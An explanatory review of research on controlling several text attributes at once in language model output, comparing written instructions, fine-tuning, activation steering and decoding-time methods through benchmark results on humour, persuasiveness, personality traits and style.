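# Controlling combinations of attributes in language model output: what written instructions can do, and when training or other methods are needed

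## What it means to control several attributes at once

A language model writes text piece by piece, computing at each step how probable every possible next word is, given the words so far. Controllable text generation is research on how to make language models write text with chosen properties, such as a given length, tone or reading level. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, split the field into hard control, which covers form and vocabulary (a paragraph count, a required keyword), and soft control, which covers abstract qualities like sentiment and style.

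Suppose someone asks a model for an email that is slightly funny, moderately persuasive and short. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) started from a very similar request in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, though their experiments used arguments, stories and descriptions of data. Humour and persuasiveness are attributes, properties that a text can have to some degree. Shortness is also an attribute, but the user can easily turn it into a constraint, a requirement that the email either meets or fails, such as "under 120 words". Nobody has a comparable rule for "slightly funny". Gârbacea and Mei (2022) listed this difficulty among the field's basic obstacles in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, noting that a tester can often check whether a text satisfies a constraint but can seldom measure how far it does.

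### Fineness, number and rarity

The email is hard for three separate reasons, which discussions of "control" often run together.

Fineness means specifying how much of an attribute the output should have. "Make it funnier" specifies only a direction, so almost any joke will do, whereas "slightly funny" specifies a point on a scale. Labroo and colleagues used five levels, from 0 (none of the attribute) to 4 (as much as possible). *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. If a user requests a slightly funny email and gets a hilarious one, the error is miscalibration, because the requested attribute moved too far. If the email has the right amount of humour but is twice as long, the error is a side effect, a change nobody requested. The paper defines steerability as how closely a model's outputs match users' goals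 over a wide range of goals, and measures the shortfall as a distance in a space with one axis per attribute.

Putting levels in the right order is easier than hitting each one. Labroo and colleagues asked for all five levels of an attribute and computed the rank correlation between the levels requested and the levels delivered, where 1 means perfect order. A model asked for five levels of humor would score 1 even if its texts ranged only from deadpan to faintly amusing, as long as each was a little funnier than the last. A high score therefore shows that the model changes the attribute in the right direction, but not whether a text requested at level 3 matches what the user meant by 3.

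Number is how many demands the same output must meet. It can cause difficulty even when no fineness is involved. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gives the example of a short essay on renewable energy that must have exactly three paragraphs, avoid the letter "e", use no word longer than eight letters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Each rule is either met or broken, and the difficulty lies in meeting them all at once.

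Rarity is how seldom the requested attributes occur together in ordinary text. Chang and colleagues contrast "more formal and longer", a frequent request, with "more formal but shorter", a rare one. A model may learn to link attributes that often occur together in its training text. In a hypothetical example from Liang and colleagues, the cheerful training texts are mostly about science and the gloomy ones mostly about finance, so a model told to be positive may drift towards science. They call this a spurious correlation. Rarity also affects testing. Benchmarks that researchers assemble from real chats lean towards common requests, as Chang and colleagues point out, so a model can do well on them and still fail on unusual combinations.

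A combination of attributes can be rare without being impossible. The standard formula for reading difficulty depends on sentence length and syllables per word, while the formality score that Chang and colleagues use depends on the mix of parts of speech, so a writer can in principle change one without changing the other. Other combinations are impossible, such as a text with at most 50 words and at least 150. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) found 15 such contradictions among 231 pairs of instructions and separated them from the pairs that a model could satisfy but does not.

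Most combinations of attributes are rare when there are many attributes and each is divided into fine levels. Labroo and colleagues studied humour, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness and formality. Six attributes at five levels each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, learned from roughly 13,000 written demonstrations. That is less than one per combination, even if every demonstration had been about style. Modern training sets contain millions of examples, and a million spread evenly would give each combination 64. But real text is concentrated in familiar combinations, so nearly all of the 15,625 get few examples or none.

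Pairs are far more manageable. Six attributes form 15 pairs with 25 settings each, and a developer could cover all 375 cases. Controlling all six attributes at once therefore depends largely on whether a model that has seen individual attributes, or pairs of them, can handle full combinations it has never seen. This ability is called compositional generalization.

### Two ways to count success

Suppose a model writes 100 emails, each of which must meet the same ten constraints. The per-constraint rate is the fraction of the 1,000 individual checks that succeed. The joint success rate is the fraction of the 100 emails that pass all ten checks. In symbols, let s(i,j) be 1 if email i meets constraint j and 0 if it does not. The per-constraint rate is the average of all the s(i,j). The joint rate is the average, over emails, of the product of each email's ten values, and that product is 0 if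 the email fails any constraint.

Papers use different names for the rate at which outputs meet each constraint and the rate at which they meet all of them. *FollowBench* (2023), an early test with stacked constraints, uses "soft" and "hard" satisfaction rates, and Vasileva uses "marginal" and "strict" ones. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which presents a training method for such tasks, says the strict rate matters because it reflects whether an output is fully usable. For example, someone who needs an email under 120 words that mentions the deadline has little use for one that meets only one of those requirements.

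The per-constraint rate and the joint rate can differ widely. If a model meets each of ten constraints 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The average email then satisfies nine of the ten constraints, but about two emails in three violate at least one. To meet all ten 90% of the time, the model would have to meet each constraint about 99% of the time.

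That calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If they aren't, the joint rate in the example could be anything from 0%, if every email had exactly one failure, to 90%, if the same ten emails failed everything. The evidence suggests that real models are fairly close to the independent case. Vasileva tested 15 models, the strongest of them GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, and found an average correlation between failures of only 0.067, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the failures always coincide. However, *Instruction Stacking Collapse* reports that for about 12% of the satisfiable pairs, the model meets both instructions less often than their separate rates predict. One pair asked for exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions", and the model never delivered both.

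*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides real data to compare with the worked example. It tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conversations with demands like "keep the persona of a tour guide". The models met 90.6% of the individual demands. Tasks had 6.8 demands on average, and the share of tasks with every demand met ranged from 53.0% for the weakest model to 76.5% for the strongest. Multiplying the individual rate across 6.8 demands predicts a share of 0.906^6.8, or about 51%. The actual shares are higher partly because this calculation uses the average number of demands, while tasks ranged from one demand to twenty and the short ones are much easier to complete. The rest of the difference may come from misses clustering on hard tasks.

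The same formula helps separate the three difficulties of number, fineness and rarity. The joint rate is p^k, where p is the success rate per constraint and k is the number of constraints. The joint rate falls steeply as k grows. Finer targets lower p because they are easier to miss. Rarity, if it matters, makes p for one attribute depend on the settings of the others, which the formula leaves out. For example, a model that easily keeps a long email formal could then do so less reliably in a short one.

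### Four means of control

A base model, which has had only its initial training on a huge amount of text, does not follow instructions. If asked for an email, it may continue the text of the request instead, perhaps with another request. Developers change this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses. They then usually use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's own outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Barolo explains that both steps change the probabilities from which the model draws its next word.

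Prompting controls a model's output only through the text the model receives. The user writes "slightly funny, moderately persuasive, under 120 words", perhaps adds an example or two, and does not change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). This costs almost nothing and anyone can do it.

Training adjusts the model's weights so that it can control the attributes. A developer might collect emails labelled with their levels of humour and persuasiveness and fine-tune the model on them, or have the model write emails and reward those that match the requested levels. The developer must do this before the user makes a request, and needs either data or a reliable way to score the model's output.

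Activation steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes. The engineer finds a direction in that activity associated with an attribute, for example by comparing the model's activity on funny and dull texts, and adds a multiple of that direction at each step. The engineer can then adjust the humour by changing the size of the multiple.

Decoding-time control adjusts a model's output probabilities without changing anything inside the model, usually using a second model. Suppose a model writing an email gives one possible next word a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. A classifier estimates that the email will be funny with probability 0.1 after the first word and 0.6 after the second. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.08 and 0.12, which rescale to 40% and 60%, so the second word is now more likely.

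### Two ways of scoring, and what each misses

All the percentages above depend on a person or an automated system deciding whether a text met the request. A verifier is a program that decides this by rule, such as by counting words or searching for a keyword. It gives the same result every time, but it doesn't distinguish near misses from large ones. Vasileva gives the example of a 48-word text with a target of 50 words, which fails just as a 500-word text would.

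The larger gap is that a text can meet every rule and still be useless. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used verifiers as the reward in reinforcement learning. Their 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's score rose from 25.5% to 44.6% on a test of unfamiliar constraints, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality. Given a problem about a flower shop's profits and some required keywords, one over-trained model kept repeating the keywords and never addressed the profits. Pyatkin and colleagues add that many constraints in real use are hard to check with a program. Humour is an obvious example.

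For those, researchers use a judge model, a language model that scores or compares outputs. Judges can assess nearly everything, but they make errors. When Labroo and colleagues had a judge model rank all five versions of a text at once, it too often ranked the first one last, so they switched to comparing two at a time, in both orders. Xu and colleagues scored the same responses with three judges and found that the choice of judge changed a model's score by up to 8.7 points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Any two judges agreed on 94 to 96% of single demands. At 95% agreement per demand, two judges would agree on every demand in a typical task only about 70% of the time if their disagreements were independent.

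Judge models do worst at judging degree. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared their verdicts with human labels on 653 constraints, each labelled as met, partly met or violated. The judges were good at recognising met constraints, weaker on violated ones and weakest by far on partly met ones, which they tended to pass as fully met. Over five repeated runs, commercial judges such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 changed their verdict on roughly 3 to 15% of constraints, and the small Llama 3.2 3B did so on 35%. A partly met constraint is similar enough to a moderate level of persuasiveness, though not quite the same, to warrant some caution about any fine-grained score from a single judge.

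### Four views on how to get the email

*From Instruction to Output* (2026), a review of prompting, rates prompting as effective for controlling a single dimension of style, but suggests that controlling several at once may need a mix of methods.

- On one view, written instructions are the best general control, because they work for any attribute that a user can put into words and need no extra machinery.
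- On another, instructions work well enough for single attributes and fail when a user combines them.
- Advocates of training hold that a model delivers combined attributes reliably only after developers have trained it on combinations.
- Advocates of steering and decoding-time methods would add the control while the model writes, by adjusting its internal activity or its next-word probabilities.

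## The view that written instructions are the best general control

The first argument for written instructions is that they require little of the user. If a draft of an email is too jokey, the user types "drier" and gets a new one in seconds. Most people also use the strongest models through a chat window or a paid interface, where they cannot access the weights or the internal activity, so they cannot use the rival methods.

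Instructions are also easy to combine. A user can describe any of the 15,625 combinations of six graded attributes in one sentence. A developer who relies on training or steering must prepare something for each attribute, and perhaps for each combination.

The same words can also work on many models. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, wrote prompts that use adjectives such as "extremely talkative" to give a model a personality. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) and *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reused that method on other models, and both checked its effect on them. A steering vector, the direction used in activation steering, works only on the model it came from unless someone trains a conversion to another model.

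Convenience would count for little if instructions worked badly. In direct comparisons, though, they have often won.

### A contest over 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with three kinds of fine-tuning and eight kinds of steering on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (about 2 and 9 billion parameters). It used 500 concepts from a list of automatically written descriptions, such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling". The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a concept into its answer. For example, if the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction asks for a pasta recipe, a good answer is a usable recipe that mentions the bridge.

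A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on three counts: how well it incorporated the concept (c), how well it related to the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). Wu and colleagues combined the scores with the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), which is 0 if any score is 0. A fluent answer that incorporates the bridge well but leaves out the recipe scores 2, 0 and 2. Its ordinary average would be 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0. The measure is therefore similar to the joint success rate, though less strict, because strength on one count cannot make up for total failure on another.

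For prompting, another language model turned each concept description into a prompt, which the team placed before the instruction. The other methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, while LoRA trains a small set of additional weights and LoReFT learns a compact edit to the model's internal activity. DiffMean, the simplest steering method, finds its direction by subtracting the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, and the engineer turns up one of them. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns its direction by training.

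The table averages the scores over the two layers tested in each model. The maximum is 2.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DiffMean | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting averaged 0.894 over both models, and LoReFT, the best of the fine-tuning methods, averaged 0.741. The two methods tied on the smaller model, but on the larger one prompting's score rose by half and LoReFT's by less than a tenth. This is consistent with prompting depending on how well a model understands instructions, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

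The steering methods did worse than prompting even though Wu and colleagues tuned their strength. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and measured it on the other half. Prompting had no strength to tune. Stronger steering could bring out more of the concept, but it made every steering method worse at following the instruction.

Prompting won with a score of just 1.07 out of 2, and Wu and colleagues tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts. Many of the concept descriptions concern particular words more than broad qualities. They think this partly explains why sparse autoencoders scored poorly. Some newer steering methods have outscored prompting on AxBench.

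The experiment also complicates the argument that instructions save the cost of data. A set of 144 training examples cost about $0.008, because a language model wrote them. At that price, a developer could buy a set for each of the 15,625 combinations for about $125. But the team got the examples of each concept by instructing GPT-4o-mini to work it into its answers, so the trained methods learned from the output of a different model that had been prompted. If instructions could not produce some combination, a developer could not get examples this way and would need human writers or a way to pick rare successes out of many attempts.

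### From general intent to exact wording

AxBench does not separate broad concepts from narrow ones, so its averages do not show whether prompting holds up as requests become more specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests this. It covers language features, sentiment and personality, each at three levels: what to express, how to express it, and which exact wording to use. In sentiment, for example, the broadest request is for enthusiasm, the next is for celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest is for the word "hooray". In language features, the requests go from more redundancy, to immediate paraphrase, to the literal characters "(i.e.,".

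There are 72 concepts, eight at each level of each domain. The team had a language model write the test questions and then rewrite them so that their phrasing would not hint at the concept. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers on the same three criteria as in AxBench, but from 0 to 4. The models tested were Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

On Gemma-2-9B, plain prompting averaged 3.10, and prompting with three worked examples 3.12. The best steering method, RePS, which trains a steering vector on pairs of matching and non-matching answers, averaged 2.56. Averaging the scores over the three domains shows where the gap arises:

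| Method on Gemma-2-9B | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompting with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |

For broad requests, steering performs about as well as plain prompting, with a very slight lead. As requests become more specific, steering falls behind. Xu and colleagues report that DiffMean's score in SteerEval falls from 2.76 to 0.07, which differs slightly from the averages in the table but shows the same collapse. When the request was for exact wording, the simple vector added almost nothing to what the model did without it.

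The other two models followed the same pattern, with one exception. Plain prompting on Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.10 for exact wording in language features, and three worked examples raised that to 3.15. But on Gemma, examples lowered the score for exact wording in sentiment from 2.99 to 2.71. In further tests with up to 16 examples, adding more usually helped little with exact wording and sometimes made it worse. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model picks up accidental features of the examples.

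The narrowest level favors prompting, so the collapse there is weaker evidence against steering than it appears. A prompt that asks for "hooray" contains the word, so the model only has to copy it. DiffMean applies the same change throughout the answer, which suits an overall tone much better than a particular string that should appear once or twice. Someone who wants a fixed phrase in an email has no reason to use a steering vector. The middle level is a fairer comparison, and there prompting leads DiffMean on Gemma by 0.36 points on a four-point scale, which is a real but not overwhelming advantage.

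More important for the email, both benchmarks reward an answer for expressing a concept, but neither includes requests for a chosen amount of it, such as "slightly funny". They show that prompting can produce an exact form, which is one part of fineness, but they don't test whether it can produce a chosen level, which is the other part.

Both also test one concept at a time, and Xu and colleagues say they did not test combinations of concepts. In the formula p^k, these experiments help estimate p, the success rate for a single demand, when no other demand is present, but they do not show whether p stays the same when there are five demands. They also provide little evidence about rare combinations. SteerEval includes some rare targets, such as the personality phrase "self-authored", which seldom appears in ordinary writing, and prompting handled them well, but a rare phrase on its own is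 a different problem from two qualities that seldom occur together.

### Asking for an amount of personality

The best evidence on amounts comes from work on personality. Psychologists commonly describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood). Standard questionnaires measure each trait on a scale, so a researcher can ask a model in words for a certain level of a trait and then measure the level it shows.

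Serapio-García and colleagues made nine levels for each trait by putting qualifiers in front of adjectives. Level 9 of extraversion uses "extremely" with words like "energetic" and "bold", while a prompt for level 4 begins "I'm a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent". They then gave the model a 300-item questionnaire that scores each trait from 1 to 5. For each item, they took whichever of the five possible ratings the model gave the highest probability, instead of having the model write an answer.

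When a prompt set one trait, the rank correlation between requested and measured levels averaged at least 0.80 in 11 of 12 models. GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest, nearly the full range. But a high correlation can accompany a small change in scores. Mistral 7B Instruct also reached 0.80, yet its median scores moved by only 0.78 points on average between the two extremes, out of a possible 4.

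Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, replaced the adverbs with numbers. Their Big5-Scaler prompts define each trait, describe the associated behaviour and assign the trait a value, such as 70 out of 100. Cho and Cheong varied one trait in steps of ten while holding the other four at 50, and gave three open models two questionnaires. Most correlations between the assigned value and the questionnaire score exceeded 0.85. With short trait descriptions, the correlations for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, were between 0.91 and 0.99 on every trait. Llama 3 8B was much less dependable. With the same descriptions, its openness score on one questionnaire had a correlation of −0.24 with the assigned value.

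However, questionnaires are an easy test. If a prompt describes someone as extremely talkative and the questionnaire includes an item on whether the model sees itself as talkative, the model can answer by matching words. When it writes an email, it has to show the trait in its prose. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024), which instead trains models on dialogues to give them personality traits, raises a similar concern that prompting may tie a model to particular phrases that do not carry over to other settings.

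Evidence from written text is mixed. Serapio-García and colleagues had four of the models they tested write social media updates from the single-trait prompts, then scored the updates with a separate tool that infers personality from such posts. The average correlation between requested and inferred trait levels ranged from 0.68 for Flan-PaLM 540B, an older Google model, to 0.82 for GPT-4o. The questionnaires do measure something that appears in the models' writing, since questionnaire scores predicted the personality inferred from the updates with an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

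But a strong trait score does not guarantee good writing. One of the paper's sample outputs, from Flan-PaLM 540B with agreeableness set very low, repeats "I hate people" many times and then becomes incoherent. The AxBench judge would have scored it low for fluency.

Results for conversation are much weaker. Cho and Cheong gave pairs of simulated speakers random values on all five traits, let each pair talk for 20 turns, and had three judge models decide which speaker showed more of a given trait, or whether the two were about equal. The judges scored between 35.4 and 47.4, depending on the model and the judge, while guessing would score 33.3. Cho and Cheong rightly take this as a sign that the traits are recognisable, but a trait that a reader can detect only a little better than by guessing is not under control for most purposes.

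The updates came out much better than the conversations. The most important difference here is that each update prompt set a single trait, while each speaker had five. Other differences may also have contributed. The updates were about the writer's own life and came in batches of 20 or more, which gave the scoring tool plenty of relevant text, and the requested levels covered the whole scale. In the conversations, two speakers with random values might be nearly alike, and the judges had only ten short turns from each. The judges may also have made some of the errors themselves.

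### Five traits in one prompt

Serapio-García and colleagues tested that difference directly, at least on questionnaires. They set all five traits at once, each to "extremely low" or "extremely high", which gives 2⁵ = 32 profiles. They combined every profile with 50 short biographies, for 1,600 prompts per model. The table shows how far apart the median scores for the lowest and highest settings were, averaged over the five traits, when a prompt set one trait and when it set all five. The largest possible distance is 4 points.

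| Model | One trait set | All five set | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 2.52 | 71% |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 3.67 | 2.53 | 69% |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 3.02 | 2.38 | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.95 | 1.87 | 63% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 3.14 | 1.33 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.46 | 0.98 | 40% |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 2.01 | 0.62 | 31% |

Every model's scores covered a smaller range when a prompt set all five traits than when it set only one. GPT-4o kept about 70% of its single-trait range and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 40%. The loss was also uneven across traits. GPT-4o's extraversion score still moved by 3.34 points, down from 3.88, but its conscientiousness score moved by only 2.20, down from 3.62. Its agreeableness score was miscalibrated, moving in the right direction but not far enough. When a five-trait prompt called for extremely low agreeableness, the median score was 1.88, compared with 1.07 when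 the prompt set that trait alone.

A defender of instructions can fairly point out that the weakest models lost the most. Serapio-García and colleagues credit size, arguing that larger models are better able to attend to several parts of a prompt at once. But Flan-PaLM 62B kept a larger share than the 540B version, and Llama 2-Chat 70B did poorly for its size. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the experiment, dates from 2024, so a model from late 2026 may well do better with the same prompt.

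The experiment tests how many traits can be controlled at once, but the combinations also differ in how rare they are. The traits overlap in meaning. For example, the paper lists "cheerful" under high extraversion and "happy" under low neuroticism. The model has probably learned to associate extraversion with low neuroticism, so a very extraverted and very calm profile fits that association, while a very extraverted and very neurotic one goes against it. The 32 profiles include both kinds, and the scores are medians over all of them, so a model that did well on the natural profiles and badly on the strange ones would look much the same in the table as one that did moderately on all.

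It also tests only extremes. A small experiment by Cho and Cheong comes closest to testing five moderate amounts at once. Seventeen graduate students filled in a questionnaire, the researchers put each student's five scores into a prompt, and the model took the same questionnaire. The typical error (the root mean squared difference between the model's scores and the student's) was about 1.8, against roughly 2.0 for random scores. The prompts reduced the error by only about a tenth, even though the same method had produced correlations above 0.85 when one trait varied and the rest stayed at 50. More elaborate wording is not an obvious remedy, since short descriptions beat detailed ones on two of the three models in a separate comparison with random values on all five traits.

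Part of that failure may come from exaggeration rather than from the number of traits. A model that exaggerates every trait can put ten requests in perfect order and still produce scores far from a real person's, because most of a real person's scores are far from the ends of the scale.

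## The view that instructions fail when attributes are combined

In the personality experiments, models followed a prompt less closely when it set five traits than when it set one. Critics of prompting think the same happens with attributes in general. They accept that a model can make an email funnier or more persuasive on request, but say that asking for both weakens its control over each. *From Instruction to Output* adds that the attributes in a prompt often conflict, and that the model then achieves one at the expense of another.

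The personality results only weakly support this view, since most of them come from questionnaires and the five traits overlap in meaning. A better test would use ordinary writing and largely unrelated attributes, and would compare prompts that differ only in whether they mention a second attribute. Labroo and colleagues ran a test of this kind.

### Adding a second attribute to the prompt

Labroo and colleagues grouped their six attributes into three pairs: humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and assertiveness with formality. They chose these pairs because earlier research suggested that the two attributes in each are distinct, so a writer should be able to change one without changing the other. The main models were Llama 3.2 11B from Meta, Gemma 3 12B from Google and Qwen3 14B from Alibaba.

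Each model wrote brief arguments for claims (for example, that social media should not have to verify users' identities), continued short stories, and turned small pieces of structured data into descriptions, with 75 inputs per task. The prompts named the attribute, gave a level such as 1/4, and defined the two ends of the scale. Prompts for two attributes named both and gave a level for each. No prompt described what a text at level 2 should be like.

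For each input, the model wrote five versions, one per level. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of versions in both orders, which took 20 comparisons per ranking. Labroo and colleagues turned the results into a ranking and calculated its rank correlation with the requested order. For five texts without ties, the correlation is 1 − D/20, where D is the sum of the squared differences between requested and delivered ranks. Random orders average 0, and swapping two neighbouring texts gives 0.9. If the text that should have no humour is funnier than the next three, and the rest are in order, the result is 0.4.

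The two-attribute prompts came in two settings. In the fixed setting, the second attribute stayed at one level while the first went from 0 to 4. For example, a model was asked to write five stories with persuasiveness 2 and increasing levels of humour. Labroo and colleagues repeated this at every level of persuasiveness and averaged the results. In the random setting, they drew a new level of persuasiveness for each story. The judge might have to compare a mildly funny, very persuasive story with a very funny, unpersuasive one, so changes in persuasiveness could hide changes in humour.

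These are the average correlations for humour and persuasiveness in stories:

| | Llama 11B | Gemma 12B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour alone | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Humour, persuasiveness fixed | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Humour, persuasiveness random | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Persuasiveness alone | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Persuasiveness, humour fixed | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Persuasiveness, humour random | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

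When the prompt also mentioned persuasiveness at a fixed level, Llama's correlation for humour fell from 0.81 to 0.36. Qwen's fell from 0.92 to 0.90, a drop that was not statistically significant. Qwen lost some control over persuasiveness, but its stories were still close to the right order. The paper's title, *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, fits Llama's results much better than Qwen's.

The other pairs show a similar spread. Adding a second attribute at a fixed level reduced the correlation by an average of 0.25 for Llama, 0.18 for Gemma and 0.08 for Qwen across all 18 combinations of attribute and task. Some correlations hardly changed. In arguments, adding assertiveness took Qwen's correlation for formality from 0.99 to 0.97, while Llama's dropped from 0.92 to 0.56. The critics are right that a second request usually weakens control over the first attribute, but the size of the effect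 depends heavily on the model.

### Conflicting attributes or a confusing prompt

A second attribute might do harm because expressing it leaves less room in the text for the first. The model might also handle a prompt with two numbers badly, even when the attributes are compatible. The paper's results for each level of the second attribute, given in its appendix, suggest that both things happen.

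When Llama wrote stories with persuasiveness set to 0, the correlation for humour was only 0.24, lower than at any other level of persuasiveness. Stories are rarely meant to persuade, so this second request should have been very easy to meet. Competition between humour and persuasion can't explain the low correlation, because there was no persuasion to compete with. The extra number in the prompt seems to have disturbed how the model used the number for humour.

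The sample outputs give an idea of what this looks like. Llama had to argue that governments and technology companies should do more to protect online privacy. With humour alone at level 0, it wrote a sober paragraph. With humour still at 0 but persuasiveness at 3, it compared online life to an episode of "Big Brother", "minus the cool prize money". In that second set, a joke about wearing a neon sign appears at humour level 2 and again at level 4. (Llama also used the neon sign twice when the prompt set only humour, at levels 1 and 2, so its control was not perfect to begin with.)

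Gemma's descriptions of structured data look much more like real competition between attributes. The correlation for politeness was 0.97 when the prompt set only politeness, 0.94 when it also set clarity to its maximum, and 0.42 when it set clarity to 0. The descriptions are short, so making them as unclear as possible leaves little room for degrees of politeness. Assertiveness followed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.86 in very formal descriptions and 0.28 in those with no formality. Qwen's results show a weaker version of this pattern. An average over all levels therefore doesn't show which combinations fail.

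Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models in the appendix, is an example of one attribute dominating another. In descriptions, adding persuasiveness cut its correlation for humour from 0.86 to 0.39, while adding humour only lowered its correlation for persuasiveness from 0.95 to 0.94.

Clarity needs separate treatment because some models could barely control it even when it was the only attribute in the prompt. In that condition, Llama's correlation for clarity was −0.02 in arguments, and Gemma 12B's was 0.15 in descriptions. Perhaps these models, trained to be helpful, write clearly whatever level the user requests. Llama's correlation of 0.02 with politeness added is therefore no evidence about combinations, because Llama couldn't control clarity alone either. In stories, however, Gemma 12B controlled clarity well alone (0.92) and badly with politeness (0.35), and even Qwen fell from 0.89 to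 0.74. These story results are the study's strongest evidence that a fairly capable model can lose control of one attribute when it has to handle another.

Some of the losses could come from errors by the judge, GPT-4.1, rather than from the models. Three people each checked six of its rankings, and their agreement scores totalled 14 out of a possible 18 points. But they only saw rankings of texts written for a single attribute, and humour may be harder to judge in a text that is also meant to persuade. Judging errors probably aren't the main explanation, since GPT-4.1 put Qwen's two-attribute stories in nearly the right order, but they could still matter where the five versions differ only slightly.

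*Beyond Steering*, apparently an earlier version of the study, concludes that current prompting strategies are insufficient for robust control of several concepts. The published experiments support a narrower conclusion, because they tested one template, which gave numbers without descriptions, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Labroo and colleagues call this prompting "naive" and point out that larger models may behave differently.

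### Measuring changes nobody requested

Rank correlation doesn't show whether a text has the right amount of humour, and it doesn't measure any attribute that the prompt leaves out. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which strengthening one attribute of style or persona also changed untargeted ones.

Chang and colleagues designed a test that measures both. Their models rewrote existing texts, and formulas measured four attributes of each text before and after:

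- Reading difficulty is 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59, which approximates a US school grade.
- Formality rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
- Lexical diversity is the average length of a stretch of text before its vocabulary becomes repetitive.
- Length is the number of words.

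To put the four attributes on a common scale, Chang and colleagues measured 8,303 passages from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television synopses. For each attribute, they set 0 and 1 at the ends of the range that contains the middle 95% of these texts. From 0 to 1, reading difficulty runs from grade 2.8 to grade 12.9, and length runs from 78 to 1,509 words. Each text is then a point with four coordinates in what they call goal space, and each request is a movement from one point to another.

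They wanted rare requests to count as much as common ones, so they picked 64 source texts spread as evenly as possible over the space and gave each 32 goals, for a total of 2,048 requests. For each goal, they chose three attributes at random, shifted each up or down by between 0.1 and 0.7, and left the fourth unchanged. They put the goals into words with a template that used "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no adverb for changes in between.

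Chang and colleagues score the result in three ways. Let s be the starting point, g the goal and o the output.

- **Steering error** is the straight-line distance between g and o.
- **Miscalibration** is the part of that error that lies along the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested movement from s to g.
- **Side effects**, which the paper calls "orthogonality", are the part of the error at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the length of the actual movement from s to o.

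Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read but no more or less formal. The text scores 0.3 on both reading difficulty and formality. The goal is to raise difficulty to 0.7, from about school grade 6 to grade 10, and keep formality at 0.3. The model produces a text that scores 0.6 on both, which is about grade 9 and clearly more formal.

The output misses the goal by 0.1 in difficulty and 0.3 in formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32. The requested change was 0.4 and the output stopped 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The model moved the text by √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, with a component of 0.3 at right angles to the request, so the side-effect score is 0.3/0.42 ≈ 0.71. The model made three quarters of the requested change in difficulty, but it changed formality by the same amount as difficulty.

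The side-effect score is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual directions of change. When a request names several attributes, the score therefore reflects both unrequested changes and requested changes made in the wrong proportions. For example, if a user asks for +0.6 in difficulty and +0.2 in formality, and the model raises both by 0.2, the score is 0.45 even though no other attribute changed.

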